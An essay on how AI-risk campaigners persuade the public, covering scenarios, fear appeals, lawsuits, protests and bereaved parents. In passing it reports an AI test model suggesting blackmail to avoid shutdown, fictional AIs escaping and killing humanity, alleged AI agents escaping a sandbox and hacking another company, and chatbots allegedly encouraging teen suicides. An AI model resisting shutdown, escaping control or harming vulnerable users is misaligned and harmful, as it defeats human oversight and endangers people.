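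President Reagan watched the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that this, together with other events that fall, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy toward the Soviet Union. Reagan later signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. But he began placing new missiles in Western Europe within days of the broadcast, and said in public that people learned nothing new from the film. Although the diary is good evidence that the film upset him, it is weak evidence that the film changed what he did.

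### Scenarios, books and videos about AI

AI campaigners have started telling stories, though none has had an audience like that. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company month by month as its AI systems take over its research. Readers can choose between two endings, and in one the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came out that September. It is mostly argument, but its middle section tells the story of an invented AI system that escapes and wipes out humanity.

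Nobody has measured what either did to public opinion at large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the closest thing, a survey at a book event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him for another 35, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, people gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

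The change was smaller than that sounds. People chose from seven bands, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the group didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and six went down. The change was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

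The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they started out far more worried than the AI researchers who gave a median of 5% in 2023. About half of the roughly 180 people present aren't in the matched results. Some of those who are may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week or led anyone to act. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that campaigners have most to gain from audiences who haven't heard the argument before, though such people don't usually go to book talks.

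Campaigners try to reach them mainly through online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, which supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they posted was about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to make videos and other material on AI safety. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, which drew 1.8 million views. Green told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Watching a video takes little effort, and view counts can't measure whether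 anyone became more concerned or joined anything.

### Does fear make people act or look away?

Many people who work on AI risk suspect that talk of extinction makes the public stop listening. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists avoidance of thoughts about death among the barriers to such messages. This idea usually rests on terror management theory, which three American psychologists developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people manage their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. Reminders of death should then make people defend those beliefs and become hostile to anyone who threatens them. In the best-known experiment, municipal judges in Arizona who had written about their own death set an average bond of $455 in a made-up prostitution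 case, compared with $50 for judges who hadn't.

A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments reported a fairly large average effect. Then a group of American laboratories repeated one of the classic studies with more than 1,500 participants and found no effect, whether or not the laboratories had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory reply that many of the laboratories tested too few people. But this looks very much like what happened to the identifiable-victim effect, and planning a campaign around either effect would be unwise.

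If the theory is right, people might resist the idea of extinction more fiercely than a reminder of their own death. A soldier can face death more calmly by thinking that his country will survive him, and a parent by thinking of her children. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would take away those comforts. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

People who expect the end of the world don't generally seem paralyzed by it. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports research by Matthew Billet and colleagues, who found that about one in three Americans expects the world to end in their lifetime. These people saw risks such as pandemics and AI as more severe, feared them more, and were more willing to support costly action against them, though those who thought the end was in God's hands were less willing. This is a correlation, and anxiety might lead a person both to expect the end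 and to want to prevent it. But it is evidence against the idea that believing in a coming catastrophe makes people give up, unless they think nothing humans do matters.

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, is larger and more encouraging. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. They found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means a random person who got the frightening message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people what they could do about the danger, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired.

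Giving people something they can do may matter more than the average suggests. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening version made students keener to get vaccinated, but few went unless the booklet also included a campus map and instructions to plan when they would go. With the map and instructions, 28% got the injection, compared with 3% without. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues argued in 2013 that most studies of fear appeals don't test this properly. In the few that did, fear changed behavior only when people believed they could do something that worked.

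The comparison with AI is weakest here, because someone afraid of an AI catastrophe has no equivalent of an injection to get. So the finding that fear changes attitudes probably applies to extinction better than the finding that it changes behavior. Campaigners can still give people specific instructions, as Leventhal's booklet did with its map, by asking them to "call this number about this bill before Thursday" rather than to "demand that the government act".

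Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (existential risk) describes an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation, in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing about AI. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most, with 9% of its readers calling the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the hopeful article more credible and came away more convinced that regulation would work.

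The author warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Still, the results fit the older research. Fear made people take the danger seriously, and their support for a law also depended on whether they thought it would help.

### Can a vivid story mislead people?

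If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, a campaigner can raise people's estimates without giving them any evidence. Critics of AI scenarios object to this, and they have some good evidence. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The invasion made a better story, and the second group gave the higher average, 0.47% against 0.14%, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone.

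A detailed AI scenario invites the same mistake. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10). A reader who finds every step plausible may still think the story will probably come true. The dates are also a problem. Kokotajlo has said that his own median estimate for the key developments was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, but because of the title, people will call the scenario wrong if 2027 passes without them.

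An unlikely story can still describe a likely kind of outcome. If an AI catastrophe could happen in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the total chance is 20%, and ruling out one of them lowers it only to 19%. People's estimates can also be biased before any campaigner influences them. Someone who judges by memory will put the chance of an unprecedented disaster too low, and a scenario may partly correct that. But the scenario would raise their estimate just as much if the danger were imaginary. Europeans' fear of GM food, for example, was real, widespread and politically effective, but probably mistaken. When the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies in 2016, they found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were any worse for people's health than ordinary ones.

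So a campaigner can defend a scenario as an illustration if it comes with a probability and an argument that doesn't depend on the plot, but some of what works online is harder to defend. The YouTuber Drew Spartz told the audience in Berkeley about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it got 10 million views. The detail was real, but it came from an artificial test in which nobody was in danger, and a title is too short to explain that. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article was already the less credible one. An AI campaigner who loses the audience's trust has very little else to show them, whereas an anti-smoking campaigner caught exaggerating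 can still point to people with cancer.

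## Naming AI companies and executives as the people responsible

AI campaigners can't point to victims of an AI catastrophe, but they can easily name the people they think would cause one, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and several of their chief executives are famous. If people can be angry at a culprit before anyone has been hurt, campaigners may need victims less than earlier movements did.

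### Why outrage usually has a target

The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that people understand wrongdoing as one mind harming another. In his account, moral judgment needs both an agent and a sufferer, and people tend to fill in whichever is missing. In a 2010 study, Gray and Daniel Wegner had people read about a family caught in a flood while picnicking. Readers were more inclined to hold God responsible when the family drowned and no dam worker was to blame.

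AI campaigners can name a culprit but not yet a victim. In 2014 the psychologist Kurt Gray and two colleagues found that people fill in missing victims. When participants had to answer quickly, they were more likely to see a victim in acts the researchers had designed to be harmless. Jonathan Haidt, another psychologist, thinks people can condemn an act without any thought of harm, as they often do with secret, consensual incest. Either account offers some hope for a campaign without victims, but these studies mostly used acts that break a familiar taboo, and training a large AI model doesn't.

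The sociologist William Gamson recorded 37 groups of working people discussing issues such as nuclear power and failing industries. In *Talking Politics* (1992), he argued that movements need an "injustice frame", a shared belief that particular people or organizations have wrongly caused a hardship. People who blame fate or "the system" tend to put up with the hardship. Gamson also saw a danger in blaming specific targets, because people may direct their anger at a convenient villain and leave the real cause alone.

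In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink compared international campaigns and found that they did best when the issue involved bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short, clear causal chain led to whoever was responsible. The boycott of Nestlé that began in 1977 had both. Activists said that the company's marketing persuaded poor mothers to give up breastfeeding, and that babies died from formula mixed with dirty water. Keck and Sikkink chose well-known campaigns, so their finding is more a rule of thumb than a law. An AI catastrophe fits it badly because nobody has been harmed yet and the causal chain is long. The chain runs from a company to a training process, to goals that nobody intended, to the AI's escape, and then to deaths, and doubters dispute almost every link.

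Some evidence also suggests that people punish a particular wrongdoer more than an unspecified one. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), Small and Loewenstein had people play a money game in which those who had cooperated could punish someone who hadn't, identified only by a number. Players punished more when the number had already been drawn than when it had yet to be drawn, and their anger accounted for the difference. This is weak evidence, because the experiment was small and modeled on the identifiable-victim effect, which has replicated poorly.

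Tehila Kogut reported in 2011 that identifying an individual wrongdoer could also make people more lenient if they took that person's point of view. Companies are less likely to benefit from this. In experiments published in 2015, Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found that people see corporations as able to plan but not to feel, so a corporation can anger them as a villain but gets little sympathy as a victim. If they are right, campaigners would do better to name a company than its chief executive.

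### Drunk driving and the wrong of taking a risk

Drunk driving is illegal in every US state, even if the driver gets home safely. Americans reported about 147 million drunk-driving trips in 2018, and crashes involving drunk drivers killed about 10,500 people, or roughly one death for every 14,000 trips. Almost everyone thinks drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. AI campaigners can argue that a company taking a much larger risk with everyone's lives is reckless in the same way, even if no catastrophe happens.

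People readily blame those who knowingly accept a harmful side effect. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a New York park about a company chairman who is told that a profitable program will harm the environment, says he doesn't care, and approves it. Of those asked, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was good for the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Unlike many findings in this field, this one was replicated in a large international study. But the chairman's program did cause the harm, while AI executives accept only a chance of harm and usually say they care a great deal.

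People want to punish an act more when it causes harm. The psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the person intended and believed, but that how much punishment they think the person deserves depends more on what happened. A drunk driver who kills a child faces years in prison, while one who hits a tree might get a fine. So the public may agree that AI companies are behaving wrongly without wanting to do much about it.

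The history of drunk driving supports this less hopeful reading. Drunk driving was illegal long before 1980, but police and courts often treated it lightly. That year Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a driver with previous drunk-driving arrests killed her 13-year-old daughter. Victims' families then did much to make the public take the offense seriously. The law now punishes drunk drivers who have hurt no one, but the campaign to enforce it relied on victims.

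The risk is also much easier to establish for drunk driving. Researchers can count crashes, and the law sets a blood alcohol limit that a police officer can check at the roadside. Nothing equivalent exists for a company training a new model. Unlike a drunk driver, an AI executive can also say that the risk is worth taking, because AI companies claim their products might cure diseases.

### Hunger strikes and the statement against Anthropic

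In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI. In London, Michael Trazzi and then Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi asked only that the company's chief, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models (the most capable ones) if the other big developers agreed to stop too. Trazzi quit on medical advice after about a week, Sheremet lasted 16 days, and Reichstadter lasted about a month. Google DeepMind replied that safety had always been a priority, but neither company did what the strikers asked.

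A hunger striker gives the cause a visible person who is suffering, which it otherwise lacks. Reporters could photograph a thin man on a pavement who was starving himself because of what he believed the company was doing. But the strikers were hurting themselves, and a reader who thinks the danger is imaginary will be more inclined to worry about the striker than to blame the company.

The next big attempt to name a culprit did not depend on anyone having suffered. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that, alongside the statement, the organizers accused Anthropic of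 presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the statement's main target as the gap between the company's "safety" branding and its conduct.

These are accusations of hypocrisy and broken promises, so the alleged wrong has already happened and anyone can check some of it against documents, as with "Exxon Knew". This helps explain who signed the statement. The signers include Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, and Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, two founders of the climate group 350.org, also signed. Verdon could sign because the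 statement doesn't require anyone to expect a catastrophe. It doesn't propose a law either, so people who agree on who is to blame may still disagree on what to do.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on self-improving AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to that vision.

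Targeting Anthropic could lead other developers to conclude that it's safer to promise nothing, since a company that never promises to pause can't be accused of breaking its promise. The organizers can reply that a promise is worthless if a company can drop it without anyone objecting. Both points seem right, and campaigners could reduce the problem by criticizing companies that make no commitments at least as strongly as they criticize Anthropic.

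### Suing over an event that hasn't happened

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Such a suit needs a plaintiff who has already been harmed, and no AI catastrophe has harmed anyone yet.

The nonprofits answer that they themselves have been injured. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with harms threatened by the companies' models. This kind of argument has worked before under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court decided that a doctors' association could meet this test because its staff had spent time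 responding to an insurer's policy. The US Supreme Court was stricter about federal cases in 2024, ruling that a group can't gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose something, which is a good reason to bring the AI case in state court under state law.

The California law also lets a judge issue an order against someone who "proposes to engage" in unlawful business practices, so plaintiffs don't have to wait until the practice has happened. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI disputes, lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

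- having AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could get away from the companies that built them

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. It says that OpenAI didn't discover this for days, and also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs call all this "just the beginning" and ask the court to treat the companies' conduct as a public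 nuisance, meaning something that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that the nuisance claim relies on both past incidents and possible future harm.

This is a clever way to sue before a catastrophe has victims, but the remedy is far larger than the injury. A judge could accept that the nonprofits lost staff time and that an agent broke into a database, and still refuse to halt an industry. The young climate plaintiffs in *Juliana* lost for much the same reason. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical about suits to prevent such a disaster. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled as of November 13.

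Some states have asked for similar orders in cases that began with people who say ChatGPT harmed them. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for reckless conduct. Claims Journal reports that in September the state requested an order barring OpenAI from building any new model without outside supervision. The judge hadn't ruled by mid-November. After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though it didn't say Florida was the reason. Its spokesperson told reporters that safety rules should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

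### Executives who issue the same warnings

AI executives have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI for years, unlike tobacco executives, who looked like liars once their memos leaked. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". It also quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, warning of "civilization destruction".

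These quotations give a lawyer strong evidence that the executives knew of the risk, but they don't settle whether the executives were reckless. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The executives can still argue that they aren't ignoring the risk, since they fund safety research, or that the benefits justify it.

The same quotations cause problems for campaigners, because there is no secret to expose and an executive who shares the public's fears doesn't look much like a villain. Several chief executives have even said they support what the campaigners want, which is to slow development so that safety measures can catch up. Someone new to the issue could reasonably be confused about who is on which side.

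Companies that agree to slow down may be sued for it. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a case in which AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow down together. If the users win, executives will have a stronger excuse for not slowing down, and campaigners will have to ask legislators to make such agreements legal.

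### Can people blame a race?

Companies' usual defense is that stopping alone would be pointless because rivals would continue. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* explains the reasoning that a developer which holds back will fall behind without doing much to reduce the overall risk. It also describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development pressures companies to loosen their commitments further. Coxon blamed the companies more directly, saying when he resigned that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

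The defense that quitting would barely reduce the risk is stronger for each company alone than for all of them together. Suppose five companies together create a 20% chance of catastrophe, and if any one of them quit, the others would make up for most of the reduction, so the chance would fall only to 19%. Each can truthfully say that its quitting would remove only one percentage point, which adds up to five points across the companies, but if all five quit, the chance would fall by the full 20. Each company's excuse depends on the others continuing, so none can use it to reject an agreement that binds everyone. Trazzi's demand was well designed because it avoided this excuse by asking Hassabis only for a promise to stop if the others did.

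It's still hard to get angry at a race, which is close to the impersonal force that Gamson thought would leave people resigned. Campaigners can get around this by blaming whoever could stop the race. ACT UP accused President Bush of letting people die by failing to act. He hadn't created HIV, but he had the power to do more about it. President Trump has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, partly because he wants to stay ahead of China, and Congress hasn't regulated frontier AI. A legislator who votes against a safety bill is an identifiable person who has made a particular decision, and voters can remove a legislator from office but not a company's chief executive.

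Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe think fighting the companies is a mistake. The companies have the most capable models and the computers needed to study them, so outside researchers often depend on the companies for access. Employees can design safety tests, argue against a risky release and alert the public if they lose the argument. Coxon's warning carried weight because he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. If campaigners make it shameful to work at such a company, the cautious employees may leave first.

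Critics reply that cooperation also gives a company credibility it may not deserve. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and Nolan reports that the company long counted that community among its closest allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An outsider can't easily tell whether insiders have made a company safer or only made it look safer. Movements can have both insiders and protesters, as when some AIDS activists sat on government committees while others protested outside. This worked partly because everyone knew which activists were which, but a safety researcher who owns company shares is in a more awkward position.

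### Threats and violence

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly gone to threaten arson. The Next Web (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes, and that he had written online about his fear that AI would lead to human extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that officers found a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. Details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

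Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. Ellis and colleagues also describe an online threat that month against the children of Anthropic employees, and say that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier, in November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI.

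Campaign groups quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day, calls it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, also condemned it. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). A moderator had once warned him that advocating violence was grounds for removal. PauseAI and Stop AI both said he had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

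None of this shows that naming executives caused the attack. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, often from the executives themselves, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But warning of extinction and naming the people responsible are more dangerous together than either is alone, because someone convinced that a few named men will soon kill his family may start to think of violence as self-defense. A campaign that names individuals therefore has a particular duty to give angry people something lawful to do and to say clearly that violence is wrong.

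Violence also hurts the cause. Within hours of the attack on him, Altman, the head of an AI company, published a photo of his husband and their toddler, and for a few days he was the best-known identified victim in the argument over AI extinction.

Most protests have been peaceful, though not always legal, and it would be unfair to group them with firebombing. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August. Police arrested five people at a protest against Anthropic's planned share sale in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

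### Does blaming companies win support for regulation?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether blaming a company in a warning about an AI catastrophe changes what people want the government to do. Many people already tell pollsters that they distrust the leaders of AI companies, so another attack on those leaders might change little.

The closest evidence comes from campaigns that attacked the tobacco industry's conduct, such as "truth". In a 2012 review, Ruth Malone and colleagues found that these campaigns generally helped to reduce smoking. However, the campaigns often ran alongside other measures, and the reviewed studies mostly measured smoking and attitudes toward it, and less often support for laws. Unlike an AI catastrophe, smoking also already had many victims.

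Anger may also push people toward the wrong kind of policy. In a 2003 experiment that used news about drunk driving, the communication researcher Robin Nabi found that angry people leaned toward punishing offenders, while frightened people leaned toward protecting the public. AI campaigners mostly want protection, such as tests before a model's release. Someone furious with Altman might be satisfied by a large fine, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

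How campaigners express their anger can also affect public support. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in 2020 that people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property, supported the movement less than people who read about milder ones. But Brent Simpson and colleagues reported in 2022 that a radical group's tactics can raise support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. These results are compatible if the public can tell the groups apart, which may be difficult when their names are as similar as Pause AI and Stop AI.

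## The people already harmed by AI and the campaigns they lead

Campaigners who call AI companies reckless mostly warn about future harm, but some families accuse the same companies of causing deaths that have already happened. Their children are the best-known identified victims of AI. In a typical case, a teenager talked to a chatbot for months and then died by suicide or had a breakdown. Within two years of the first widely reported lawsuit, these parents had testified to the US Senate, and California had named a law after one of their sons.

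### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in Florida in 2024, at age 14. He had spent months talking to AI characters on the app Character.AI. That October Garcia sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had recently rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn Sewell into sexual conversations and isolated him from his real life, and that one urged him to "come home" after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

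The companies asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 she declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case continue. Google and Character.AI later settled with Garcia and other parents on undisclosed terms, according to The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a reprint of a March 2026 New York Times article. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) notes that the company had also struggled to make money.

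Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's confidant, helped him plan his death, and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, as Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. They say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content but never ended the conversation. They also say OpenAI could have ended such conversations because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

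OpenAI first responded with sympathy and a promise of better safeguards. In a court filing that November, it denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The case is still pending. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others against OpenAI, although one of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August a judge was still approving the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so a trial is probably some way off.

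Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is difficult. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI figures cited by the privacy group EPIC (2026). Some of them would die whatever the chatbot told them, and it may have helped others stay alive, so the number of deaths alone can't show whether it caused any. But these families have unusually good evidence about their own cases, because they can read what the chatbot wrote to their child. Maria Raine told California senators in April 2026 that she and her husband believe Adam wouldn't have become suicidal without ChatGPT, according to ArcaMax.

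### From the lawsuits to the Senate

On September 16, 2025, Matthew Raine, Garcia and a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe told a Senate committee about their sons. Raine said ChatGPT had gone from "homework helper" to "suicide coach". Jane Doe's son was alive but in a residential treatment center. Character.AI responded to the hearing with a statement of sympathy for the families.

OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers a few hours earlier, including an attempt to detect users under 18 and "blackout hours" that parents could set. O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, quotes Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who said that companies commonly make a splashy announcement just before a damaging hearing. The timing is fairly good evidence that the families influenced OpenAI, though the Federal Trade Commission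 had also begun an inquiry into several chatbot companies the week before. Character.AI went further that November and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits as well as the inquiry, so it's harder to say how much any one family influenced that decision.

The parents also had a movement to join. In 2024 Garcia told her story on a video call with parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths. One of them, Julianna Arnold, had lost her 17-year-old daughter Coco after a man Coco met on Instagram gave her fentanyl. Arnold said the call persuaded the group that "AI was our issue, too." These parents already knew how to lobby. More than a dozen had held up photographs of their children at a 2024 Senate hearing where Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stood up and apologized to them.

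They also knew that an apology might achieve little. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which they had campaigned for, but it failed in the House. Arnold and nine other families then founded Parents Rise to work on state laws too. In December 2025 parents from both campaigns protested in Washington against a plan to block states from regulating AI, and projected "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the National Gallery of Art. The Star reports that some lawmakers refused to meet them.

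In April 2026 the Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the leaders of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees in support of the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill that would ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18. Hundreds of others signed the letter. A rival bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, which OpenAI had welcomed, would instead make companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. The parents didn't name that bill, but they criticized proposals that contained only the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support", according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. They also attended a committee session on the GUARD Act.

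Other groups now use the parents' words. The Alliance for a Better Future launched in March 2026 with a video of the parents' testimony to Congress. The coalition's policy council includes people from the Heritage Foundation and other conservative groups. The coalition planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, according to *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026).

But Congress has been slow to act. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a vacuum Congress had left. In July, two senators introduced another chatbot bill, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

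### California and the right to sue

Garcia's influence is clearest in SB 243, a 2025 California law. She held a press conference with its author, State Senator Steve Padilla, and testified for it at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Padilla. The law requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind children that the chatbot is an AI and prevent it from showing them sexually explicit material (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026)).

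Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and hours later vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the stricter bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had co-sponsored it, then decided to take the issue directly to voters.

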